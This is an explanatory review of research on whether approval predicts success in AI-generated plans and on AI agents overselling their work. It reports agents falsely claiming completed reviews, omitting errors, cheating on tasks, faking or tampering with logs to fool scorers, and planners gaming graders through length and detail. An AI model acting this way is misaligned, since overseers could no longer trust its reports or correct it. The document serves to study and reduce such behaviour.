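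## Do plans that reviewers prefer turn out better when carried out?

Plans that reviewers prefer do not reliably turn out better when carried out. In one study, reviewers preferred AI-generated research ideas to ideas from human experts, but the AI ideas did no better when researchers carried out both. That study did not test the effect of approval training, because it compared an AI system with people. Another study compared a planner before and after approval training, but nobody carried out its plans. In two smaller experiments, people's trust in everyday plans and simple robot plans was a poor guide to which plans were sound.

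### Forty-three research ideas, carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) built on their earlier study, in which reviewers scored research ideas about new ways to prompt language models. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. Each idea came with a step-by-step plan for the experiments.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, 24 from the AI system and 19 from experts. They chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether the AI system or an expert had written it. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

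| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra drop for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 (p = 0.025) |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 (p = 0.001) |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 (p = 0.003) |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 (p = 0.004) |

On the form for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, 5 meant mixed results, and 3 meant mostly no improvement. The first reviewers had therefore expected the average AI idea to bring noticeable improvements on some tests, but it ended up between mixed results and mostly no improvement.

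Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, and their scores also fell significantly more on all four after execution. The human ideas' lead after execution was not significant on any measure when each idea counted once. It became significant on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews as a separate observation. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, so this method makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The data show that the AI ideas lost their lead, but they don't establish that the human ideas were better.

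### What the first reviewers missed

Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote about an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The hospital's IT manager makes the same assumption when she approves a rollback step that nobody has tested.

Reviewers of the finished projects could see results, and most commented on performance. They also noticed problems that the first reviewers almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with stronger methods, heavy computing requirements and results that were unlikely to generalize. One AI idea for making a chatbot more empathetic barely improved on simply prompting the model to be empathetic.

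Other flaws appeared as soon as researchers tried to follow the plans. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. A third included a comparison method that can't work on models whose internals are inaccessible. A reviewer could have found these flaws only by looking up each item. The researchers repaired them, as the rules allowed, so the plans would probably have scored lower if followed exactly. Human ideas needed repairs too, averaging 2.9 changes compared with 3.1 for AI ideas.

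Six AI ideas, but no human ones, proposed human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. One of these proposals included an analysis with native speakers of different languages, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. After the researchers replaced the speakers with an AI judge, a reviewer of the finished project criticized the lack of human evaluation. The planned analysis had raised the proposal's score, although it was too expensive for the person carrying out the project. Excluding these six ideas barely changed the results, so dropped human evaluations explain little of the overall drop.

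### Did the high scores just regress toward the mean?

Luck is a poor explanation for the drop in the AI ideas' average score. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each topic, so lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out in the averages. If they had picked the AI ideas with the best reviews, a drop would have been unsurprising, since those reviews would have been partly due to luck. As it was, a second panel reading the same proposals would probably have given the AI ideas about 6.0 for expected effectiveness again.

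A related explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the first reviewers' scores contained almost no information about results. If so, any group of ideas that started with a lead would lose it, whether people or an AI system wrote them. The correlations between scores before and after execution fit this explanation. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas, so those that excited reviewers more before execution tended to score lower afterward.

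If the correlation for human ideas really is close to zero, a human idea that started at 6.0 for effectiveness should also have ended near the human average of 4.8. AI ideas dropped 1.83 points more than human ideas. Their initial lead accounts for 1.17 of those points, and the human ideas' final lead, which was not significant, accounts for the other 0.66. The study shows that reviewers preferred the AI ideas as a group and that this preference didn't predict better results, but these figures don't establish that AI ideas' scores fall more than those of human ideas that reviewers liked equally well.

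The correlations are imprecise. With only 24 AI ideas, a 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the first reviews may have been moderately informative. Noise in the scores would also have lowered the correlations.

Researchers spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea, compared with 113 hours for each human idea. Less effort could have produced worse results, but reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original ideas. The researchers might equally have spent less time on the AI ideas because some of them failed early.

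Even the final scores are reviewers' opinions of a short paper. They are a better guide to quality than the first scores because the reviewers had experimental results, but they still depend on how well someone wrote up the work.

Approval training may have contributed to the gap, but this study can't show that it did, because Si and colleagues used one finished model and had no earlier version to compare it with. A model trained only to imitate research proposals might also have proposed methods that sound better than they are. The figures come from a system built on a 2024 model, and a current one might do much better.

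### Training a planner on graded research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to write research plans and compared it with the version from before training. An AI grader provided the approval used in training, and human experts judged the plans only at the end.

The researchers started from published papers. For each one, a language model wrote a research goal and a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good plan should meet, and a second model cut the list to ten. One goal was to find an automatic way to improve the documentation of software tools that language models use. Some of its criteria repeated requirements stated in the goal, such as avoiding manual work, and others added new ones, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The training set for machine learning contained 6,872 goals.

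The planner was Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the grader was a copy of it whose weights stayed fixed while the planner was trained. Only the grader received the rubric and a summary of the paper's own solution. This made grading easier than planning, so a model could give useful feedback to a copy of itself. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as specific detail, no overlooked flaws and no unnecessary cost. The criterion counted as satisfied only if the plan broke none of them. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied.

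In early runs, the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion, and AI judges tend to prefer longer texts. The researchers then limited the final plan to 750 words but set no limit on the planner's reasoning beforehand. A plan that broke the limit lost one point, as much as a perfect plan could earn. This stopped the planner from gaining reward through length, but it could still gain reward by fitting more detail into the 750 words.

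For 100 machine-learning goals, 25 experts compared plans generated before training with plans generated after it. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Share of judgments favouring the trained planner |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at addressing the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough and robust experiments | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
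| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall preference is statistically solid, though the average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained planner 31 times and the original twice. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained planner on every goal, all three would choose it about 34 times in 100 and the original about 3 times. The experts may therefore have agreed very little about which plans had improved.

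Nobody carried out any of the plans, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. The 73.4% figure for better outcomes is a forecast, like the expected-effectiveness scores that had favoured the AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues. It may be a better forecast, because the experts compared two plans for the same goal instead of scoring ideas with different goals. But without results, the study by Goel and colleagues can't show whether the trained model's plans would work better or whether approval rose faster than quality.

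### Signs of overoptimization in the training curves

Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the frozen grader, to check the planner's progress. The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but Claude's began to diverge from them around step 120. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was inflating the weaker grader's scores. Their main results use the version from step 100, so the experts judged a planner from before the scores diverged.

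The frozen grader scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude scored them as increasingly wasteful. The experts' judgments of feasibility support Claude's scores. Stopping at step 100 therefore didn't remove the problem, because the planner had already learned to write more complicated plans while its overall score was still improving. A developer who watches only the overall score could miss a flaw that grows from the start.

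The researchers also ran *ablations*, in which they changed one part of the method at a time, on a smaller planner with 4 billion parameters. Claude scored the results by the share of criteria satisfied:

| Version of the small planner | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% |
| Imitating summaries of the papers' solutions | 3.4% |
| Full method, without a KL penalty | 29.7% |
| Full method, with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
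| Guidelines only, no goal-specific criteria | 20.9% |
| Goal-specific criteria only, no guidelines | 19.8% |

Removing the KL penalty helped, even though the penalty is meant to limit exploitation of the reward. The researchers inspected the plans and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims, with no obvious exploitation. But specific detail also misled the grader late in the larger run. Without results from carrying out the plans, it is hard to tell how much of the six-point gain comes from useful detail.

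The full method also made the feasibility problem worse. Three AI judges compared plans from the small planner trained on both criteria and guidelines with plans from versions trained on only one of the two. They preferred the full version's plans overall, but on feasibility they favored them only 16% of the time against the guidelines-only version and 29% of the time against the criteria-only version.

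The summaries of the papers' own solutions describe work that researchers had completed and published, yet they satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, fewer than the trained small planner's plans did. Goel and colleagues explain that the model that wrote the summaries left out important details and made them vague. If so, a vague account of a method that worked can score lower than a detailed account of an untried one. Grading this way is reasonable for instructions to a graduate student, but it poorly predicts which method will succeed.

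Claude was also an imperfect check. When it compared whole plans, it agreed with the majority of experts only 50% of the time, barely better than chance given the base rates, while GPT-5 agreed with them 75% of the time. The judges also disagreed about the effect of training in other fields. For medical goals, GPT-5 chose the trained planner's plans 61% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%, but Claude only 29%. A second grader can reveal that a planner is exploiting the first one, but its score still doesn't measure how well the plan works when carried out.

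### How well do people judge everyday plans?

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the assistant while it worked, do both or do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the plan was sound and three for which it was flawed.

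The 63 participants who could do neither show most clearly how well people judge a plan by reading it. The trust figures are calculated from the researchers' measure of *calibrated trust*, which counts participants who trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
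| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted flawed plans 86% of the time and sound ones 87% of the time. Across all groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06. The study used just six tasks, so other plans might give a different result. Participants also only had to judge whether carrying out the plan *can* produce a correct outcome, so someone could say yes while expecting trouble.

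The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one exchange every time. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 89% of participants trusted the plan. Anyone who checked only whether the plan mentioned both exchanges would have missed the flaw.

The trip to Japan had a sound plan but failed because the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The flawed credit-card plan, by contrast, succeeded 78% of the time. Over the whole experiment, the success rate was 1.8% for the worst plans, 59% for middling ones and 67% for the best, so a good plan helped but was far from sufficient. An experiment that compares approval with results therefore has to separate flaws in the plan from mistakes in carrying it out.

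Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. Editing raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made all three sound plans worse on average. It also didn't improve participants' judgment of which plans to trust. Their trust matched the quality of the plan 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve when half the plans are flawed. After the assistant had finished, their trust in the outcome was right 64% of the time. Seeing the execution gave them information they couldn't get from the plan, but by then it was too late to reject the plan.

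### Refinement can raise trust without improving the plan

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, ran a preliminary study with 30 participants. They accepted or rejected plans for a robot with two grippers to move balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner, a classical search program, always gave correct plans. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be correct.

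One version of the GPT-4o planner let participants choose a line and have the model rewrite the plan from there. The same model did the rewriting, so the new version could also be wrong.

| | GPT-4o planner | With refinement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | 1.52 | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Trust at the end, out of 7 | 3.85 | 4.45 | +0.60 |

Neither difference was significant, and both were small, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper also reports effect sizes of around −0.8 for some non-significant differences, but these are inconsistent with its p-values, so the raw scores are more useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a revised plan must be better and checked it less carefully. That would be worrying for reviewers who ask a planner for changes and then approve the next draft, but the study is too small to do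 more than suggest it.

The researchers connect the result to fine-tuning on human feedback, which they say favours outputs that people find appealing over correct ones. They didn't test that connection, since their experiment didn't include a version of GPT-4o from before such training.

Explanations appeared to help more. They raised accuracy from 1.52 to 1.76, a significant difference, without raising trust. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and these told participants whether the plan was correct and, if not, why, before they decided whether to accept it. The result therefore provides little evidence about explanations that a planner writes for its own plans. Even with this information, participants got about one plan in eight wrong, which is more surprising than the improvement.

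Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, found that refinement also raises the scores AI judges give. A small language model wrote research ideas, refined them and scored them. Refining every idea raised the average score from 3.9 to 6.4 out of 10, and the number of distinct ideas above the quality threshold rose from zero to about 22 per run. An "execution-aware" proposal gives the details someone would need before starting work, such as a dataset and a measure of success. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Zhang doesn't claim that the scores predict results. They might not, as some of the ideas in the study by Si and colleagues show, because a proposal can name a dataset, as the rubric requires, without anyone checking that the dataset exists.

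### Training planners on results

Si and colleagues propose using the results of carrying out ideas as a reward, so that a planner learns from what worked. Some systems for programming and mathematics already do something similar, proposing new solutions based on how earlier ones performed when run.

Testing research plans takes much more work. Goel and colleagues used 6,872 machine-learning goals. Carrying out eight plans for each goal, or about 55,000 plans, would take nearly 5.7 million hours of expert work if each plan took 103 hours. Automated systems could reduce those hours for work done on a computer, but Goel and colleagues point out that no faithful simulator exists for much of medicine, and that testing a half-trained planner's flawed plans on real patients would be unethical.

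A cheaper option, which Si and colleagues also suggest, is to train a model to predict results from past projects and use its predictions as the reward. The model would learn from results instead of reviewers' preferences, but it would still be a proxy, and a planner could learn to exploit its mistakes. It would also need results from a fair sample of plans. Organizations rarely carry out the plans they reject, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked, so the available data would contain little information about bad plans.

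The rubrics of Goel and colleagues are a partial compromise. They came from papers whose authors had carried out the research, so some criteria probably reflect lessons learned in the process. The grader could check whether a plan included those lessons, but not whether a new combination of steps would work.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether approval training makes approval a less reliable guide to results, researchers would need to give the same tasks to a planner before and after that training and carry out both sets of plans. Goel and colleagues had experts judge plans from both versions but report no results from carrying them out. Si and colleagues do report such results, but for only one version of the model.

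The people carrying out the plans shouldn't know which version of the planner wrote them. They would also have to carry out rejected plans, or at least a random sample of them, to measure the false-acceptance rate. The researchers should record both that rate and the share of plans that succeed, since the two can rise together.

The labor required is a serious obstacle. Suppose training raised the false-acceptance rate from 41% to 65%, as in one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues. An experiment would need roughly 64 flawed plans from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If half of all plans were flawed, that would mean carrying out 256 plans. At 103 hours each, the work would take about 26,000 hours, six times what the 43 researchers spent.

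A simulation like the one used by He and colleagues would make the experiment far cheaper, because a computer can carry out each plan in moments. Researchers could also run each plan many times, which would help them tell whether it failed because it was unsound or because of bad luck. The tasks would have to be hard enough that a current planner often fails, and the results might not transfer to research or hospital migrations.

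## Do today's AI systems oversell their work?

Today's AI systems often oversell their work, at least on long tasks that are hard to check. In 2026, researchers compared what AI systems reported with logs of what they had done, and found many claims of finished work that didn't match the logs. These systems are *agents*, which carry out a task and then describe the result, so a reviewer has to judge a report as well as a plan. Training on approval is a plausible cause of the overselling, but the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

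### One user's experience with two models

In April 2026, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by its researcher Ryan Greenblatt that describes in detail how AI systems oversell their work. Greenblatt used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large projects, often with little supervision. The models stopped early and claimed to have finished, left failures out of their reports, and made sloppy work look thorough.

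In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt it. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It didn't add a way to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they ran code that hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

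His other examples are similar:

- A model ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, but the model reported only that the task was done.
- A model built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw.
- A model merged several solutions to an optimization task and didn't clearly flag that one of them had got its high score by cheating.

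The model acknowledged each problem as soon as he asked about it. This is evidence against simple ignorance, especially for the script errors. But the model may have missed the problems when it wrote the report and found them only because a direct question prompted it to check.

Greenblatt also tried to force the models to finish. One setup let the model stop only after it output a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. The model sometimes output this statement when it was false, and at other times cited time constraints that didn't exist.

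The account is based mainly on one user's experience with two models, both of which now have successors, and partly on what other people told him. He gives few counts of the behaviour, and he says his unusually hard tasks probably make it more common and more visible. In many cases he finds it hard to tell whether a model was misaligned or just not capable enough.

### Apparent success as a learned habit

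Greenblatt's hypothesis is *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He thinks it is mostly a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training, rather than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage, but he worries that stronger versions could become dangerous.

He suspects that the scores used in training cause the problem, because graders can't properly check some of the tasks. A grader can see when a model attempts a difficult step and fails, but may not notice when a confident report leaves that step out. Training then favours the omission, just as selection favoured hidden flaws when disclosing them lowered approval. The models most often skipped parts that were difficult and hard to check automatically, which fits this explanation.

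Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using these systems, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.

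### Comparing reports with logs

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. All the files for a task fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so length did not force any model to skip files. The researchers then checked the logs and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

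By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed that their review was complete, and in another 27% they didn't disclose that they had missed anything. The table gives the results for the eight proprietary models.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Incomplete runs that claimed a complete review | Incomplete runs that misled, by false claim or omission |
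|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 95% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 100% | 55% | 85% |

The four open-weight models misled in 65 to 85% of their incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, so a test that counted false statements but not omissions would have rated it the most honest model in the table.

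Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. An agent can't report a defect it hasn't read, so the false claim itself didn't cause the extra misses. But someone who sees only the two reports can't easily tell which review was complete. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77% of the defects, but their users knew there were files left to check.

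These rates don't describe everyday use. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

The best figures for ordinary work come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers annotated 435 reports from randomly sampled coding sessions with real users. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what they supported. The reported accuracy of the researchers' detection methods implies that about one in five individual claims was unfaithful. Some of those may still have been true, since a claim can be correct without evidence in the records. The study doesn't compare models.

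Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it in isolation with a simulated client, and assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real services. The hospital's migration plan has a similar flaw, because it presents the existence of Friday's backup as proof that staff can restore it in time.

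Careless mistakes should sometimes make work look worse than it was. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the errors only made the work look better. All nine final reports that conflicted with the records described the work as complete, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with them. Nine reports are too few to measure a bias precisely, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had rewarded the appearance of success.

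### Have newer models improved?

It is hard to tell whether newer models oversell their work more or less than older ones, because none of these studies compared them on the same tasks. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, and he thinks this was mostly because its context window was five times as large. He also saw more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had started giving it harder tasks at around the same time.

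In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, stronger models tended to open every file in more of their runs, so they had fewer gaps to disclose. When they did leave gaps, they weren't significantly more honest about them. GPT-5.6 Sol misled users in 56% of all its runs, compared with 75% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The difference arose almost entirely because Sol finished more reviews. Users benefit from this improvement, but when an agent does skip files, its false claim of completion is no easier to recognize.

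Developers acknowledge the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work, and that Anthropic now scores its Claude 5 models on false completion claims. They also cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This explanation supports Greenblatt's suspicion about grading, and OpenAI could inspect its own training.

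OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later but still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may still have helped, since o3 might have done worse on these reviews. But honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are merely long and tedious.

### Research agents that admitted failure

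Agents don't always oversell their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave its work on one question a 2 and on the other a 1, both clear rejections.

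The agents handled all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. After critical reviews of their research design, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers more appealing. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed. Subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every case. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a negative finding.

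An agent can still exaggerate a negative result. One agent tried a few ways of using signals inside a model to detect a change in the data. When these failed, it concluded that no usable signals existed, which the expert reviewer called "a huge leap".

These agents knew the criteria for judging their papers and went through many rounds of critical review, which may have made candour more rewarding than it was in Greenblatt's projects, but two research questions are too few to establish that. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, though this matters more for the low scores than for the absence of faked results.

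### How write-ups mislead AI reviewers

Developers and users often ask a second AI system to review an agent's work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' criticisms, but it mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints and usually gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

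An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although their other reviews were far more negative. An agent that chooses which reviews to pass on can therefore make its work look better without misquoting anyone.

Greenblatt writes that an AI reviewer that relies on an agent's write-up may accept the agent's explanations as well as its facts. For example, it may accept that a skipped step is a "documented limitation" or future work, or that an experiment that ignored the instructions was a control. Reviewers were also less critical when the agent wrote their instructions. Their scores could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

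*BadScientist* (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers that another AI system had fabricated. They often did, and frequently recommended acceptance even after flagging integrity concerns. When asked to judge whether papers were fabricated, they did barely better than chance. Adding explicit integrity checks sometimes raised the acceptance rate. The reviewers were older models, such as o3 and GPT-4.1.

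Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, was much better at checking coding agents' reports when it had more specific instructions. They first compared a plain request to find unfaithful claims with instructions to pick out each checkable claim, compare it with the records and give evidence, looking for the kinds of error the researchers had found earlier. The model had access to the same logs in both cases.

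| | Plain request | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 40% | 13% |
| Alarms that were correct | 79% | 91% |
| Unfaithful share of claims that raised no alarm | 10% | 3% |

Specific instructions cut the share of unfaithful claims missed (the false-acceptance rate) by about two thirds. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but users had to press a "Load more" button. Only the reviewer with specific instructions noticed. That reviewer could also be too strict. It objected to a claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file, even though the installation normally creates it.

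The results probably differ from those of *BadScientist* partly because Yang and colleagues' reviewer could compare the report with logs. A reviewer who has only a fabricated paper can look for inconsistencies, but won't find any if the fabrication is consistent. The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the logs.

Logs help only if they are genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues recount that some agents expected the scorer to read their logs and tried ways to tamper with them. METR, an independent evaluator, found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs.

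Reviewers may also become less reliable once agents work to satisfy them. When Greenblatt's system ran regular reviews and used them to decide what to do next, separate reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging the project's quality. Goodhart's law would predict this if the reviewers shared the same weaknesses. Greenblatt estimated that checks he tailored to specific problems resolved about 80% of one and 50% of another.

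### What happens when researchers optimize for persuasion?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether optimizing a model to be convincing makes it less accurate, which studies of misleading reports can't show. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part in the experiments, and most of them talked with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues.

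The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In one experiment, two Llama models wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N selection. This method increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

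Training on persuasive material didn't always have this effect. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed persuasiveness.

The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. Selection favoured replies with more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Selection can therefore make a model less accurate even when the falsehoods themselves don't add to its persuasiveness, if the model gets more facts wrong as it tries to supply more of them.

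The loss of accuracy was modest in that experiment, and selection had a smaller effect on the persuasiveness of commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o differed more. The March 2025 version, which came a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed between the versions, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

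In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed models to persuade people but didn't train them for it. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speeds and message lengths, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

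Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants hardly noticed when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but a reviewer could already have approved a plan by then.

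People chatting about politics have less reason to check facts than a manager responsible for patient records. Still, Greenblatt noticed that reports on unfinished work often contained long lists of things the agent had done, which gave little useful information but implied that the task was complete. If reviewers respond to the number of claims as the participants in the political chats did, training on their approval will favour longer lists. A migration plan with forty accurate statements would then make the hospital's manager more confident, and reading it would leave her less of her one free hour to ask whether anyone has tested the restore.

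## Which changes to training or review reduce false acceptance?

In some experimental settings, false acceptance falls when raters judge advice after seeing where it led, when critics point out errors, or when developers train models to write answers that are easier to check. But most tests of critics and debate used answers that nobody had optimized to convince the judge.

A remedy can lower the false-acceptance rate and still leave training favouring flawed plans. In the earlier example where reviewers mark plans down for admitting risks, they approve 95% of plans with hidden flaws but only 80% of sound ones. If a critic lowered the 95% to 85%, plans with hidden flaws would still come to outnumber sound ones, but in round 30 instead of round 11. To prevent this, the critic would have to bring the figure below 80%, unless reviewers also stopped marking plans down for admitting risks.

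The penalty on agreement with users corrects one known bias. A general remedy has to work on flaws that nobody has listed in advance.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A rater who judges a plan before anyone carries it out has to predict what will happen, and the plan itself influences that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses *hindsight simulation* so that raters don't have to make this prediction. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this before giving a rating.

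They tested the method on a shopping chatbot. The user chooses among three products and needs one with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the table of features. The user's utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and up to 1 for buying one with it, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings.

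When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. After training with hindsight, it correctly said that none had 8K resolution.

Two hundred people then shopped with the help of two trained versions of Llama 3 8B. They rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

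| Ratings used in training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

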